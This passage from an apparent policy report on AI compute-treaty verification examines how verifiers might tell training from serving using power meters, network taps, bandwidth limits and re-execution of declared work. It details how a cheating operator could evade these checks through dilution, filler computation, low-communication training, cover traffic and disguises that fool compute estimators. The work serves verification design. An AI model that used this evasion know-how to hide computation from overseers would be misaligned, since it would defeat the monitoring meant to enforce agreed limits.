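Engineers' preference for storage in the rack makes the verifier's job harder. Choukse and colleagues favour it because a site battery leaves the equipment between the battery and the chips exposed to power swings. *EasyRider* adds that operators can buy rack batteries gradually as a site grows. A verifier would prefer one large battery, since a single meter behind it might be enough. With storage in the racks, a site with 83,000 chips in racks of 72 needs at least 1,150 meters, and someone must open every rack to install them.

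The verifier must also know where all the energy storage is. Data centres already have batteries for backup power, and an operator could use some of them to smooth the load. Inspectors would need to trace the power supply from the grid connection to the chips and check later that nobody had changed it.

Filler computation smooths the power reading wherever the meter is placed, because it flattens the chip's own draw. The current probe that Gargiulo and Kulp tested might distinguish filler from training by its faster electrical pattern, but they didn't include this kind of smoothing among their disguises. Their experiments used one chip at a time, so there was no gradient exchange to fill.

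A verifier also can't rely on the meters that operators already have. Meta's power-control system reads each device once a second and averages the readings over seven seconds, which would almost erase a cycle near 1 Hz. That is adequate for operators, who use these meters to avoid tripping circuit breakers. Meta chose the seven-second average so that brief spikes wouldn't cause unnecessary slowdowns.

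### Training and serving on one cluster

Keeping separate chips for training and serving can leave some idle when demand for either falls. Google Cloud describes scheduling software that continuously balances the mix of work across its machines to keep them busy and reduce the power they draw while idle. Meta planned its cluster's power supply for training, the most demanding use, but can assign the chips to training or serving.

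Electricity prices and grid limits give operators another reason to mix jobs. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius' *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026) reports a five-day trial on 96 Nvidia chips in London in December 2025. When asked to change the cluster's power draw, sometimes without warning, scheduling software limited the chips' power or paused less urgent jobs. It met all of the more than 200 power targets, including a 30% cut within 40 seconds. The sponsors want operators to use the same method to protect serving and urgent training while moving other work to off-peak hours.

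All the jobs in the trial were fine-tuning or similar training, so it didn't test mixing training with serving. Jobs started and finished at random, which made the total power draw noisy. The rack meters took readings every 20 seconds or every minute, too slowly to show whether the regular rhythm of training was still visible. But the trial does show that software can hold a cluster's average power close to a chosen level while the work on it changes. An operator could therefore make training draw about as much power on average as the serving it declared.

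What a shared meter registers depends on how the operator divides the chips. Suppose a 100 MW site devotes 20% of its capacity to training, by letting a fifth of its chips train all the time. If the training power falls by 30% as before, the line has an amplitude of about 3 MW. The other 80 MW might supply 5,600 servers with eight chips each. If each server's draw varied independently by about 5 kilowatts, most of the variation would cancel out, leaving a total of

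5 kW × √5,600 ≈ 0.37 MW,

spread over many frequencies. The line would stand out clearly. Real servers aren't entirely independent, but isolated jumps like those that Patel and colleagues measured in inference clusters don't produce a steady line. Sensors on individual chips would also find a fifth of them training with no disguise at all.

The operator could instead have every chip train for a fifth of the time. If the chips trained in one block of 4.8 hours a day, a facility meter would collect about 58 five-minute samples of ordinary training daily. An occasional spot check might miss that, but continuous monitoring would not. To hide the run from a permanent meter, the operator has to switch between training and serving every few seconds. A one-second training step followed by four seconds of serving would repeat at 0.2 Hz, below the range that Kimpson and colleagues search, although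 weaker spectral lines at multiples of that frequency could still reveal the training.

Fine mixing is harder for the operator. The chips may need room in memory for both models, and users shouldn't have to wait while a training step finishes. Smoothing software has a related problem. Choukse and colleagues considered filling the dips in power with useful low-priority work, but found that saving and restoring such a job would delay the smoothing and slow the main job. Oracle also says that useful filler would be ideal, but prefers short calculations that can start and stop cleanly. The *CTRL* system, which runs training and inference on the same chips, suggests that fine mixing is possible when the work needs both.

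### Is dilution uneconomic?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that dilution would make a frontier training run too expensive. If training gets only 20% of the computing, a 100-day run takes 500 days, or needs five times as many chips to finish on time. The argument is sound if the other 80% goes to decoy inference, because the operator wastes that computing.

But suppose the operator has paying customers for that 80%. It could train for 100 days and then serve customers for 400, or mix the two for 500 days. Both plans provide the same amount of training and serving on the same chips. Apart from any slowdown caused by mixing, the only disadvantage of the mixed plan is that the new model is ready on day 500 instead of day 100. The operator also starts earning from customers 100 days earlier.

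A 400-day delay could still be decisive. A company that wants to sell the best available model may find that its competitors have overtaken it, and a state that wants the model for a particular crisis may get it too late. The longer run also gives the verifier five times as many days to detect it or hear from a whistleblower. But an operator may be willing to wait if it mainly wants to have the model eventually and expects the agreement to hold back everyone else.

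An operator with a large serving business can avoid the delay too. If it has five times as many chips as the run needs, it can spread the training across all of them and finish in 100 days. It gives up a fifth of its serving capacity during that time, the same as if it had trained openly on a fifth of the chips. If those chips would otherwise have been idle at night, it gives up even less.

The claim that dilution is uneconomic is therefore most convincing for the largest runs, because few operators have several times as many chips as such a run needs. It's much weaker for a run just above a legal limit. By the arithmetic used earlier for the draft treaty, 830 chips as fast as an H100 could perform 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks. That is 1% of the chips at Meta's site, and GB200s are considerably faster than H100s.

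Such a run would also be hard to find with a single site-wide meter. It would draw about 1.5 MW, and its line would have an amplitude of around 0.2 MW, compared with random variation from serving of about 0.5 MW by the estimate above. Averaging over many minutes might still reveal a steady line, but the operator would need much less smoothing to hide it.

Meters closer to the chips would help if the training chips were close together. Meta's site has 60 main switchboards, each supplying around 2.5 MW, so a 1.5 MW run behind one switchboard would account for more than half of its load. The operator could spread the run across all 60, so that training made up about 1% of the load at each. The chips would then have to exchange gradients across five buildings.

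## Network traffic, low-communication training and cover traffic

Gradients sent between buildings pass through a limited number of cables, which a verifier could tap. Even if the traffic were encrypted, its volume might reveal training, because a synchronous run moves far more data than a chatbot's replies contain. But the difference depends on where the tap is, and developers have commercial reasons to invent training methods that need much less traffic.

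### Inside and outside the facility

The earlier example of a run at the draft treaty's limit trains a 91-billion-parameter model on 1,000 H100s, with one step every 5.5 seconds. At two bytes per gradient, each copy of the model produces 182 GB of gradients per step, so it must send about 33 GB a second on average, in regular bursts, and receive about as much.

If the same chips served the finished model, they would process at most 2.2 million tokens a second. A token is about four characters of English, or 4 bytes, so the text entering and leaving the whole cluster would total less than 9 MB a second. It would move in small pieces at irregular times.

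This contrast disappears inside a server. When a model is too large for one chip, several chips often compute each layer together and combine their results before starting the next. Suppose a model has 80 layers, represents each token by 8,192 two-byte numbers, and combines results twice per layer. Each token then causes about 2.6 MB of traffic among the chips, so a 500-token reply causes 1.3 GB, even though it leaves the building as 2 KB of text. Scher and Thiergart therefore doubt that traffic within a server can be used to distinguish training from inference. Inference can also cause heavy traffic between servers. If an operator runs prefill and decoding on chips in different servers, it must move the record of each conversation between them, which can be several gigabytes.

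The direction of network traffic might distinguish training from inference better than its volume does. Scher and Thiergart describe a rule under which an operator declares that one group of chips holds a model's early layers and another group holds its later layers, and the network lets data flow only forward. Training would fail because the backward pass must send gradients the other way. They expect the rule to require custom networking equipment and say it is unclear how easily an operator could get around it.

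Serving needs a little return traffic because each new token has to go back to the first layer before the model can produce the next one. In the example above, 16 KB per token would go forward and only 4 bytes would come back, so a tight cap on return traffic would work about as well as a ban. An operator could still train any model small enough to fit within one group.

At the facility's boundary, the difference is reversed, because ordinary training keeps its gradients inside. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) notes that a training run should normally exchange no data with the outside world, while a server sends replies all day. A busy facility with no apparent customers would look suspicious, but the missing traffic is easy to fake. The 1,000-chip site would need to send about 760 GB of fake replies a day and have some outside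 computers send the requests. A tap at the boundary therefore does little to detect a run that fits inside one facility. It becomes useful when the run spans several facilities, or when the verifier draws boundaries around smaller groups of chips.

### One exchange after many steps

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, dates from 2023. Each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far their weights have moved. If θ_old stands for the weights they all started from and θ_m for the weights at site m, the average change across M sites is

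Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m).

A second optimizer treats Δ as a gradient and updates the shared model, which every site then copies. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and two sites move it to 0.44 and 0.48. The decreases are 0.06 and 0.02, so Δ, their average, is 0.04, and plain averaging would set the weight to 0.46. DiLoCo also uses earlier values of Δ, which gives a much better model than plain averaging.

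Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo worked with up to 500 local steps between exchanges, with a small loss in performance. Since each exchange is about as large as a set of gradients, exchanging once every 500 steps cuts traffic by a factor of about 500.

Longer intervals between exchanges tend to harm learning. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) trained a language model on two machines and reported its perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Perplexity was 34.1 when the machines exchanged gradients at every step, 35.4 with DiLoCo exchanges every 128 steps, and 36.4 with exchanges every 512. With four machines, however, perplexity was lower when they exchanged every 128 steps (33.3) than at every step (34.1), so differences of about one point may be partly chance.

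The original DiLoCo sends less data in total but still sends it in large bursts. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach, using 24 fragments and exchanging one at every step, so each fragment was exchanged every 24 steps. Dividing a model by layers had left some steps with no exchange and made the traffic uneven. Dividing it into fragments of nearly equal size evened out most of the traffic without a clear loss of quality.

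Seferis and Fist argued that a low-communication run would leave a recognisable pattern because its exchanges happen at regular intervals. This describes the original DiLoCo well. Google has since spread the exchanges into a nearly constant stream of fragments to reduce peak bandwidth. This also makes training harder to recognise, because a network tap would pick up much less of a pattern.

Google's system also lets each group of chips train at its own speed, which would change what a power meter registers. Chips within each group still stay synchronized, so a facility with eight equal groups might produce eight weaker lines at slightly different frequencies instead of one strong line. If the groups were in eight facilities, each facility's meter would register only one line.

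Groups can also join and leave during a run. Douillard, Rush and colleagues began with four groups and intermittently added up to 12 more, to imitate chips that become free at night. The run finished in 62% of the original time with no clear loss of quality, although the model had only 2 billion parameters. An operator with idle serving capacity in several places could use that capacity for training in the same way.

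### The largest runs so far

Prime Intellect trained *INTELLECT-1*, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens across up to 14 sites. The sites exchanged updates every 100 steps, sending 8 bits per parameter.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, with at most 20 participants contributing to each update. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. By the 6N estimate, the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, almost half the draft treaty's limit and nearly 50 times the level at which the treaty would require approval.

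Its method, SparseLoCo, sends only the most important changes. For every block of 4,096 weights, a participant sends the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That averages

64 × (2 + 12) / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter,

compared with 32 bits for an uncompressed gradient. Each participant keeps a record of the changes it didn't send and adds them to later updates, so most of the information arrives eventually. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes the use of the same method for models of up to 8 billion parameters as well.

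The table compares these runs with ordinary training that sends a 32-bit gradient at every step.

| Method or run | Model size | Steps between exchanges | Bits per parameter | Reduction in traffic | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DiLoCo | At most 1 billion | Up to 500 | 32 | 500 times | Small loss of performance |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 100 | 8 | 400 times | 18% of time spent on exchanges |
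| Decoupled DiLoCo | Up to 9 billion in direct comparisons | 24 | 16, or 4 in one test | 48 or 192 times | No clear loss of quality |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 30 | 0.22 | About 4,400 times | 5.5% of time spent on exchanges |

The 5.5% figure for Covenant-72B needs some caution because the reported communication time doesn't match the reported connection speeds. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of training, with upload speeds of at most 110 megabits a second and download speeds of at most 500. At 0.22 bits per parameter, an update is about 2 GB, which would take 143 seconds to upload at the maximum speed. Downloading 19 other updates would take ten minutes. Either the connections were faster than stated, or the description leaves something out.

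The effect on quality is also uncertain. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. Meta's model was trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but it dates from 2023, and training data and recipes have improved since. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model on the same data in the ordinary way.

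Google did make such comparisons on smaller models. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the company's announcement of the work, reports average benchmark scores of 64.1% for the new method and 64.4% for ordinary training. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method cut the required bandwidth from 198 to 0.84 gigabits a second. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

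Epoch AI is less optimistic about model quality. Using published scaling experiments, it estimates that dividing a DiLoCo run among eight sites harms the model as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extrapolating to 10,000 sites gives a factor of 6. This doesn't necessarily contradict Google's results, because benchmark averages may be too coarse to show the difference. A cheater with a few large sites would need a modest 50% more compute to make up for the loss, but one who had to split a run among thousands of small groups would need much more.

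It is unclear which run is the largest. Lidin and colleagues claim theirs is the largest globally distributed pre-training run, in both model size and compute. But *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a framework for models with more than 100 billion parameters and claims the largest model trained on decentralised clusters. The two claims may rest on different definitions, since clusters can be decentralised without being spread across the internet.

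In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional ones. It attributed the gap mainly to how few chips volunteers and small companies can assemble, and expected that bandwidth would not be the limiting factor for some time. The chip shortage would not constrain a state or large company that wanted to cheat, because it would already have the chips.

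### Cover traffic

Cover traffic hides a pattern by adding data that carries no useful information. Most research on it comes from internet privacy. In website fingerprinting, someone who intercepts an encrypted connection can't read the web page, but can often guess which page it is from the sizes, directions and timing of the packets. Encrypted chatbot replies can leak information in a similar way if the server sends each token separately, because the packet sizes may vary with the lengths of the tokens.

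Defences pad packets to a common size, send dummy packets, delay real ones, or put several tokens into one packet. The most thorough simple defence sends equal packets at a constant rate, whether or not there is anything to send. If nothing may wait, the constant rate must equal the peak rate, so

extra traffic = (peak rate ÷ average rate) − 1.

A connection that averages 1 MB a second but sometimes needs 10 would have to carry 10 all the time, an overhead of 900%. Allowing some delay reduces this overhead. Defences with less overhead pad only part of the traffic and leave some of the pattern, which a better classifier may detect.

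Training updates can tolerate more delay than a web page can. In Lidin and colleagues' Covenant-72B run, sending a 2 GB update in 70 seconds would produce a burst of about 28 MB a second. Spreading the update over the whole 21-minute cycle would take only 1.6 MB a second, without any padding. But the update would then arrive a full cycle late, which might harm learning. Douillard, Rush and colleagues allowed a delay of two steps, whereas a cycle in the Covenant-72B run lasted 30 steps.

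*NoLoCo* (2025) reports up to 4% better perplexity than DiLoCo while training without any exchange that involves all participants at once. A verifier looking for many sites communicating at the same moment might therefore find nothing, even if the cheater added no cover traffic.

But a cheater needs cover traffic for weeks or months, while a website visitor needs it only for seconds. This gives the verifier far longer to accumulate small differences between real and imitated traffic. The verifier also has evidence that an internet eavesdropper lacks, such as the facility's power draw.

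Detection rates from internet privacy research may not hold for AI training. None of the work on traffic discussed here tests a classifier of training and serving against deliberate mimicry, or even reports its accuracy on undisguised traffic. O'Gara and colleagues suggest classifying workloads with measurements from network switches, but they don't test the idea. Baker and colleagues list the analysis of tapped traffic among the unsolved research problems. The evidence for traffic classifiers is therefore weaker than the evidence for classifiers that use chip counters, current probes or power meters.

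### What padding cannot remove

Seferis and Fist argue that an operator who masks a job can add fake activity but can't reduce the computation and bandwidth that the job needs. If the verifier flags every job above some limit, whatever its pattern, adding traffic only makes detection more likely. Padding can therefore defeat a classifier that looks for a pattern much more easily than it can defeat a limit on volume.

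For a limit of r bytes a second, a run that lasts T seconds and an update of U bytes, the argument becomes

number of exchanges ≤ r × T / U.

No choice of timing or packet size changes this inequality. But low-communication training makes U much smaller and reduces the number of exchanges, so the claim that disguise can't reduce the necessary bandwidth holds only for a fixed training method. Seferis and Fist accept that their approach would fail if sites could train with almost no communication. They thought a 1,000-fold reduction would still be detectable in frontier training, and that it was unclear whether low-communication methods would scale. Covenant-72B has since cut communication about 4,400-fold, at a larger scale than the experiments they cite.

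Their proposed rule flags a job as potential training if its total operations, its speed or the bandwidth between its servers exceeds a threshold. They suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ total operations, which a large serving site would reach within days. They accept such false alarms because only a few companies run jobs this large, and further inspection could clear any job flagged by mistake. A second rule adds up the computation of jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. This seems reasonable for cloud customers who claim that their jobs are unrelated. It is less helpful against a state, which Scher and Thiergart describe as effectively a single customer that can divide its work however it likes.

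#### A limit for text

Suppose a site serves a trillion-parameter model at a million tokens a second. At 4 bytes per token, it sends 4 MB a second, and the verifier sets this as the limit. An update with two bytes per parameter contains 2 TB, so sending it would take

2 × 10¹² / (4 × 10⁶) = 500,000 seconds,

or 5.8 days.

This might not prevent training, because the site may not need to send anything. Serving at that speed takes about 5,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If those chips trained instead, they would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in the same 5.8 days, without any gradients crossing the boundary.

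A useful limit must therefore apply to each group of chips too small to complete the run alone, such as a rack. This also makes the limit much stricter, because a rack of 72 chips would serve only about 14,400 tokens a second, or 58 KB of text, but its update would be as large as one from the whole site. The table shows how long it takes to send one update at several limits.

| Format of the update | Size | Whole site, text only (4 MB/s) | One rack, text only (58 KB/s) | One rack with spare capacity (10 MB/s) | One rack with 100 video streams (62.5 MB/s) |
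|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 2 TB | 5.8 days | 402 days | 2.3 days | 8.9 hours |
| 4 bits per parameter | 500 GB | 35 hours | 100 days | 14 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 0.22 bits per parameter, as in Covenant-72B | 27 GB | 1.9 hours | 5.5 days | 46 minutes | 7 minutes |

At 58 KB a second, sending even the most compressed update would take almost as long as the whole training run would take on 5,000 freely connected chips. But no honest operator could work within that limit, because demand varies and customers send long documents and images. A verifier might so allow 10 MB a second per rack, more than 170 times the average needed for text, and a cheater would use the spare capacity.

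If the racks together process 4 million tokens per step, each step would take 12 seconds, and the racks would complete about 230 steps in the 46 minutes needed to send a compressed update. That is well under the 500 steps DiLoCo ran between exchanges, but far more than the 30 that Lidin and colleagues ran with such strong compression. Nobody has shown that a trillion-parameter model would learn well with both this much compression and this many steps between exchanges. The limit would allow about 183 exchanges over 5.8 days, while Covenant-72B, a smaller model that trained on far more tokens, used more than 3,600.

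Dividing the run among 69 racks would also make it less efficient. Epoch AI's rule of thumb implies it would need about 2.3 times as much compute. Each rack would have to hold the entire model and its optimizer data, or move some of that data to host memory.

Limiting incoming traffic would constrain a cheater even more. In Lidin and colleagues' design, each participant downloads every other participant's update. With 69 racks, that is almost 1.9 TB per exchange, which would take over two days at 10 MB a second. A cheater could instead combine the updates on one machine and compress the result again before sending it back. But because different racks would usually choose different weights to report, the combined update would have to be compressed less or lose more information. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that 4 bits per parameter worked about as well as 16 when they combined updates,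 but 2 bits caused an unacceptable loss of quality. A verifier should therefore limit traffic in both directions.

#### Video and new weights

Text is unusually compact. A rack that handles 100 video streams at 5 megabits a second each needs 62.5 MB a second, over a thousand times as much as it needs for text. At that rate, sending a compressed update would take about seven minutes, or 36 training steps, which is close to the interval between updates that Lidin and colleagues used successfully. An AI system that watches a computer screen or controls a robot could need a lot of incoming bandwidth for video, while one that generates video needs outgoing bandwidth. The verifier could assign such services to separate racks with their own limits, but would then have to stop the operator from disguising updates as video.

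Honest operators must also be able to install new models. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would take 2.3 days to load at 10 MB a second, so operators would probably ask for an exception. Inspectors could supervise each installation, which would be practical if new models arrived every few months but not if operators updated them every day.

Reinforcement learning with separate chips for rollout and learning depends on such frequent updates. The rollout chips send out answers as text, which fits easily within the limit, and the new weights they receive can arrive late. Epoch AI describes asynchronous systems in which the rollout chips often work with weights two to five steps old. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's reinforcement learning run, the chips that generated answers used four times as much compute as those that trained the model, so about 80% of the run's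 compute went to machines whose outgoing traffic consisted of answers.

LoRA makes the incoming updates small too. If the added matrices contain 0.4% as many numbers as the original weights, as in the earlier example, an update for a trillion-parameter model is about 8 GB. At 10 MB a second, it would arrive in 13 minutes without compression. Evolution strategies need even less data, since workers can exchange scores instead of gradients. So a bandwidth limit is a much stronger obstacle to training a large new model than to fine-tuning one already on the chips.

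## Checking declared work instead of recognising its type

Bandwidth limits and workload classifiers are both meant to rule out training without establishing exactly what the chips are doing. A verifier could instead require the operator to declare every job, then check that the declared jobs ran and that together they account for all the computing the chips could have done.

A cheater only has to make training resemble serving in a few measurements to fool a classifier, but fooling a check of declared work takes records of requests and answers that the verifier can reproduce by rerunning the requests. The obvious way to get such records is to serve the requests, which uses up chips the operator wanted for training. An operator could still declare its serving truthfully and train on the remaining capacity, so the second check matters as much as the first.

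The simplest version is bookkeeping. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate, for each customer,

compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips,

and report the totals twice a year to the US agency in charge of export controls or to accredited auditors. Providers would also have to share information to catch customers who split their work. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach, is harder to establish than the hours and the number of chips, and if the provider itself is the suspect, all the figures come from the suspect.

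### The low-trust design

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a stricter system for rival states that don't trust each other's chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the paper as a working draft, and its author, Cankaya, invites readers to find mistakes in it.

Suppose a user sends a request to a group of a few hundred chips. Every network cable between the group and the outside world has a tap that computes a hash of the traffic, a short string of digits that serves as a fingerprint. Anyone who has the original data can recompute the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data or, in practice, find different data with the same hash. The hashes go to the verifier, and a splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy, so the operator can confirm that the tap sent nothing else.

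The operator keeps the original data and writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which jobs. The operator can't alter the data afterwards, because altered data would no longer match the hashes.

Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must load the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own facility. The set includes at least three systems: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each system checks the data against the hashes, reruns the computation and compares the result with the recorded one. A verdict comes out only if all the systems agree.

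Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to vouch for. Cankaya proposes giving these chips the recorded inputs but not the recorded answer, and having a much simpler trusted device compare their answer with the recorded one. A compromised chip then can't pass the test by copying the recorded answer.

If the operator can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the new answer differs from the recorded one, the declaration may be false, or there may be a technical fault.

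Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give a detailed design for the tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They note that taps at the boundary directly prevent only the smuggling out of results, not hidden work inside the boundary. That is still a serious obstacle for a cheater, because a secretly trained model is of little use until its weights leave the site or it starts answering requests, and its answers wouldn't match a re-run of the declared model. But a state could keep the weights on its own disks until it withdrew from the agreement.

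### Why the share of training is too coarse

Cankaya expects that knowing the total number of training operations, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to catch covert development or deployment. In Cankaya's argument, states might agree to use only approved models, ban certain uses such as fraud or help with weapons, and keep models' reasoning readable. The hardest violation to catch would be an approved model doing forbidden work, which is inference anyway. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, but asks readers of the draft whether this is too ambitious.

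This is partly a claim about what an agreement should cover. A treaty that only limits training compute doesn't require anyone to know what users ask a chatbot. But the ratio is a poor measure even for such a treaty, because a small share of a large site's computing is still a lot. The ratio also depends on how the parties count the answers that chips generate for reinforcement learning.

### Estimating how much computation ran

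To check that the declared jobs account for all the computing, a verifier needs an independent measure of how much computing was done. One researcher built an estimator on two linked Nvidia V100s, an older data-centre chip. It estimates how many operations a training job took from the chips' power draw, how busy their memory is and how much data passes between them. The researcher recorded 88 configurations of a small language-model training job ten times each, then repeatedly calibrated the estimator on a random two thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest.

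A linear formula had a median error of 12.9% using power alone. Adding the other two signals raised the error to 15.1%. A small neural network using all three signals had a median error of 10.4%.

The researcher then tried to fool the estimator, excluding any disguise that more than doubled the chip-hours. The strongest disguise raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst configuration the estimate was 41% too low. With an error that large, a run that appeared to use 10²⁴ operations would have used 1.7 × 10²⁴. The neural network was the most accurate version of the estimator on ordinary jobs and also the easiest to fool. Pausing the job didn't change the estimate much but made the monitoring software count one job as four, which matters if a legal limit applies to each run separately.

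The same person attacked and defended the estimator, so a dedicated opponent might do better. The researcher also calibrated it only on training jobs that kept the chips at least 80% busy. Its accuracy in counting operations at a site that mixes training with serving is unknown.

#### What a power meter can rule out

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much computation a deceptive operator could hide from a power meter. Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies. On an A100, the choice of number format changed it by a factor of 13.5, and the values of the numbers changed it by a factor of 1.88, since multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. If the declared work used less energy than it could have, the operator can use the difference for hidden work.

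As a share of the chip's capacity, the hidden work can't exceed the smaller of

[h × (r_high − r_low) + P/F] / r_hidden and γ × (1 − h).

The first limit comes from energy and the second from time on the chip. h is the share of the chip's capacity the declared work uses. r_high and r_low are the most and least energy one declared operation might take (2.19 and 1.10 trillionths of a joule), and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation takes (0.51 trillionths). P is the uncertainty about the power the chip draws apart from computing (41.2 watts), and F is the chip's peak speed (3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second). γ is the hidden work's maximum speed divided by the declared work's, which is 2 if the hidden work uses 8-bit integers and the declared work uses 16-bit numbers.

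The worst case for the verifier is h = 0.42, where both limits come to about 1.16. The meter then can't rule out hidden work equal to about 116% of what the chip could do in the declared format. This figure assumes that everything favours the cheater at once. In an actual test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without raising the total energy above that of an honest run.

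The limit falls if the verifier knows more or can make stronger assumptions:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work the meter can't exclude |
|---|---|
| The declared work used its declared number format | 116% |
| The same, and hidden work uses 16-bit numbers too | 66% |
| Re-running the declared work shows its energy cost | 34% |
| The same, and hidden work uses 16-bit numbers too | 23% |
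| Re-running, and hidden work costs as much energy as real language-model layers | 7.1% |
| The same, and the chip's other power draw is that of a chip in use | 5.9% |

The 16-bit rows are probably more realistic for hidden training, because developers rarely train large models entirely in 8-bit integers. The 116% figure is also pessimistic because its least demanding hidden operations multiply zeros, which does not train a model.

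Re-running helps only if the verifier knows what clock speed the operator's chip ran at during the original work, because clock speed affects voltage and thus energy. Kimpson and colleagues say that no independent method for establishing the clock speed is ready for use. Without such a method, the limit stays near 100%. The last two rows rest on measurements of two configurations of a single model layer. The limits all apply to one A100, and the paper gives none for a whole facility.

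### How much training fits inside an accounting error

Cankaya uses a fleet of 200,000 chips as an example. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the fleet performs 6.9 × 10²⁴ a day, almost seven times the draft treaty's limit for a training run. If a share e of this can go missing unnoticed, a hidden run of L operations takes

L / (e × 6.9 × 10²⁴) days.

| Share that can go missing | Time to hide 10²⁴ operations (limit for a new model) | Time to hide 10²³ operations (limit for further training) |
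|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 1% | 14 days | 35 hours |
| 0.1% | 145 days | 14 days |
| 0.01% | 4 years | 145 days |

The estimator's 10.4% is a median for single jobs, and some of that error would cancel across a fleet. If 100 equal jobs had independent random errors of 10%, the error in their total would be about 1%. But errors that an operator causes deliberately would all go in the same direction, so they wouldn't cancel. Making a run at the treaty's limit take a full year would require the accounts to balance to within 0.04%, and none of these methods is nearly that precise.

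Random re-execution copes with large fleets much better. If a share p of the records is false, then n random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 0.1%, 3,000 checks give a 95% chance, however many chips the fleet has.

A patient operator could lower p by training more slowly, but that gives the verifier more days to check. Suppose every record represents the same amount of computing, and the hidden run takes the place of work that the records claim. With k checks a day, the number of false records the verifier can expect to find over the whole run is

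k × 10²⁴ / (6.9 × 10²⁴) ≈ 0.145k,

whether the run takes a month or a year. About 21 checks a day therefore give a 95% chance of catching it. For further training at the lower limit of 10²³ operations, the verifier would need about 207.

Even slow methods seem able to handle such numbers. Cankaya's backup plan uses zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic proofs that would let the operator show that a computation produced the recorded answer without revealing the data. Existing software took about 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, a rate of about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya estimates that a model a hundred times larger would take ten times as long, so two GPUs could produce the 21 proofs in a day.

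The calculation holds only if the hidden training replaces declared work. If the operator does all the work it declares and trains on the leftover capacity, there is no false record to find.

### Capacity the records leave unused

Even a busy server has some spare capacity, because decoding is limited by memory and leaves much of the chip's arithmetic hardware idle. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson tested whether a probe on the power cable could reveal training that uses this spare capacity. Kimpson trained a small model on an H200 while another program served requests on the same chip.

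One model was fitted only to recordings of the declared work (decoding, prefill and idling), and it flags any stretch of current that looks unlike them. It had no examples of training, yet it flagged every five-second window in which training shared the chip with inference, and at least 99.9% of windows in each of four other groups of disguises. On a separate test day, training alternated with inference in 188 episodes lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds.

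The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but less than half an hour of that was serving and the rest was idling. The operator also didn't adapt to the detector, and Kimpson didn't test diluted LoRA, the hardest disguise to detect in the earlier experiments.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the work differs from the declaration. Ordinary non-AI programs set it off almost continuously, which is acceptable if the rules require operators to declare everything. The check is stricter than a classifier because a disguise has to resemble this operator's own serving, not just look unlike training.

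The weak point is the reference recording, which inspectors must make on the operator's chips. When Kimpson left prefill out of it, the monitor flagged all prefill, so the verifier would at least notice a problem. Other errors gave no such warning. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 windows, separate from the recordings used to model declared work. Adding 18 windows of training to those 340 cut detection of the least visible hidden run to zero, with no extra false alarms. A simple test wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the monitor still caught ordinary undisguised training.

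Inspectors would therefore need to make sure nothing else runs while they record a reference. They would also have to come back, because references that Kimpson made in a few minutes on one day flagged 29% of ordinary decoding on other days. An operator with dozens of models and irregular traffic would need a far larger reference than Kimpson's, which covered one model.

### Rounding, secrecy and scale

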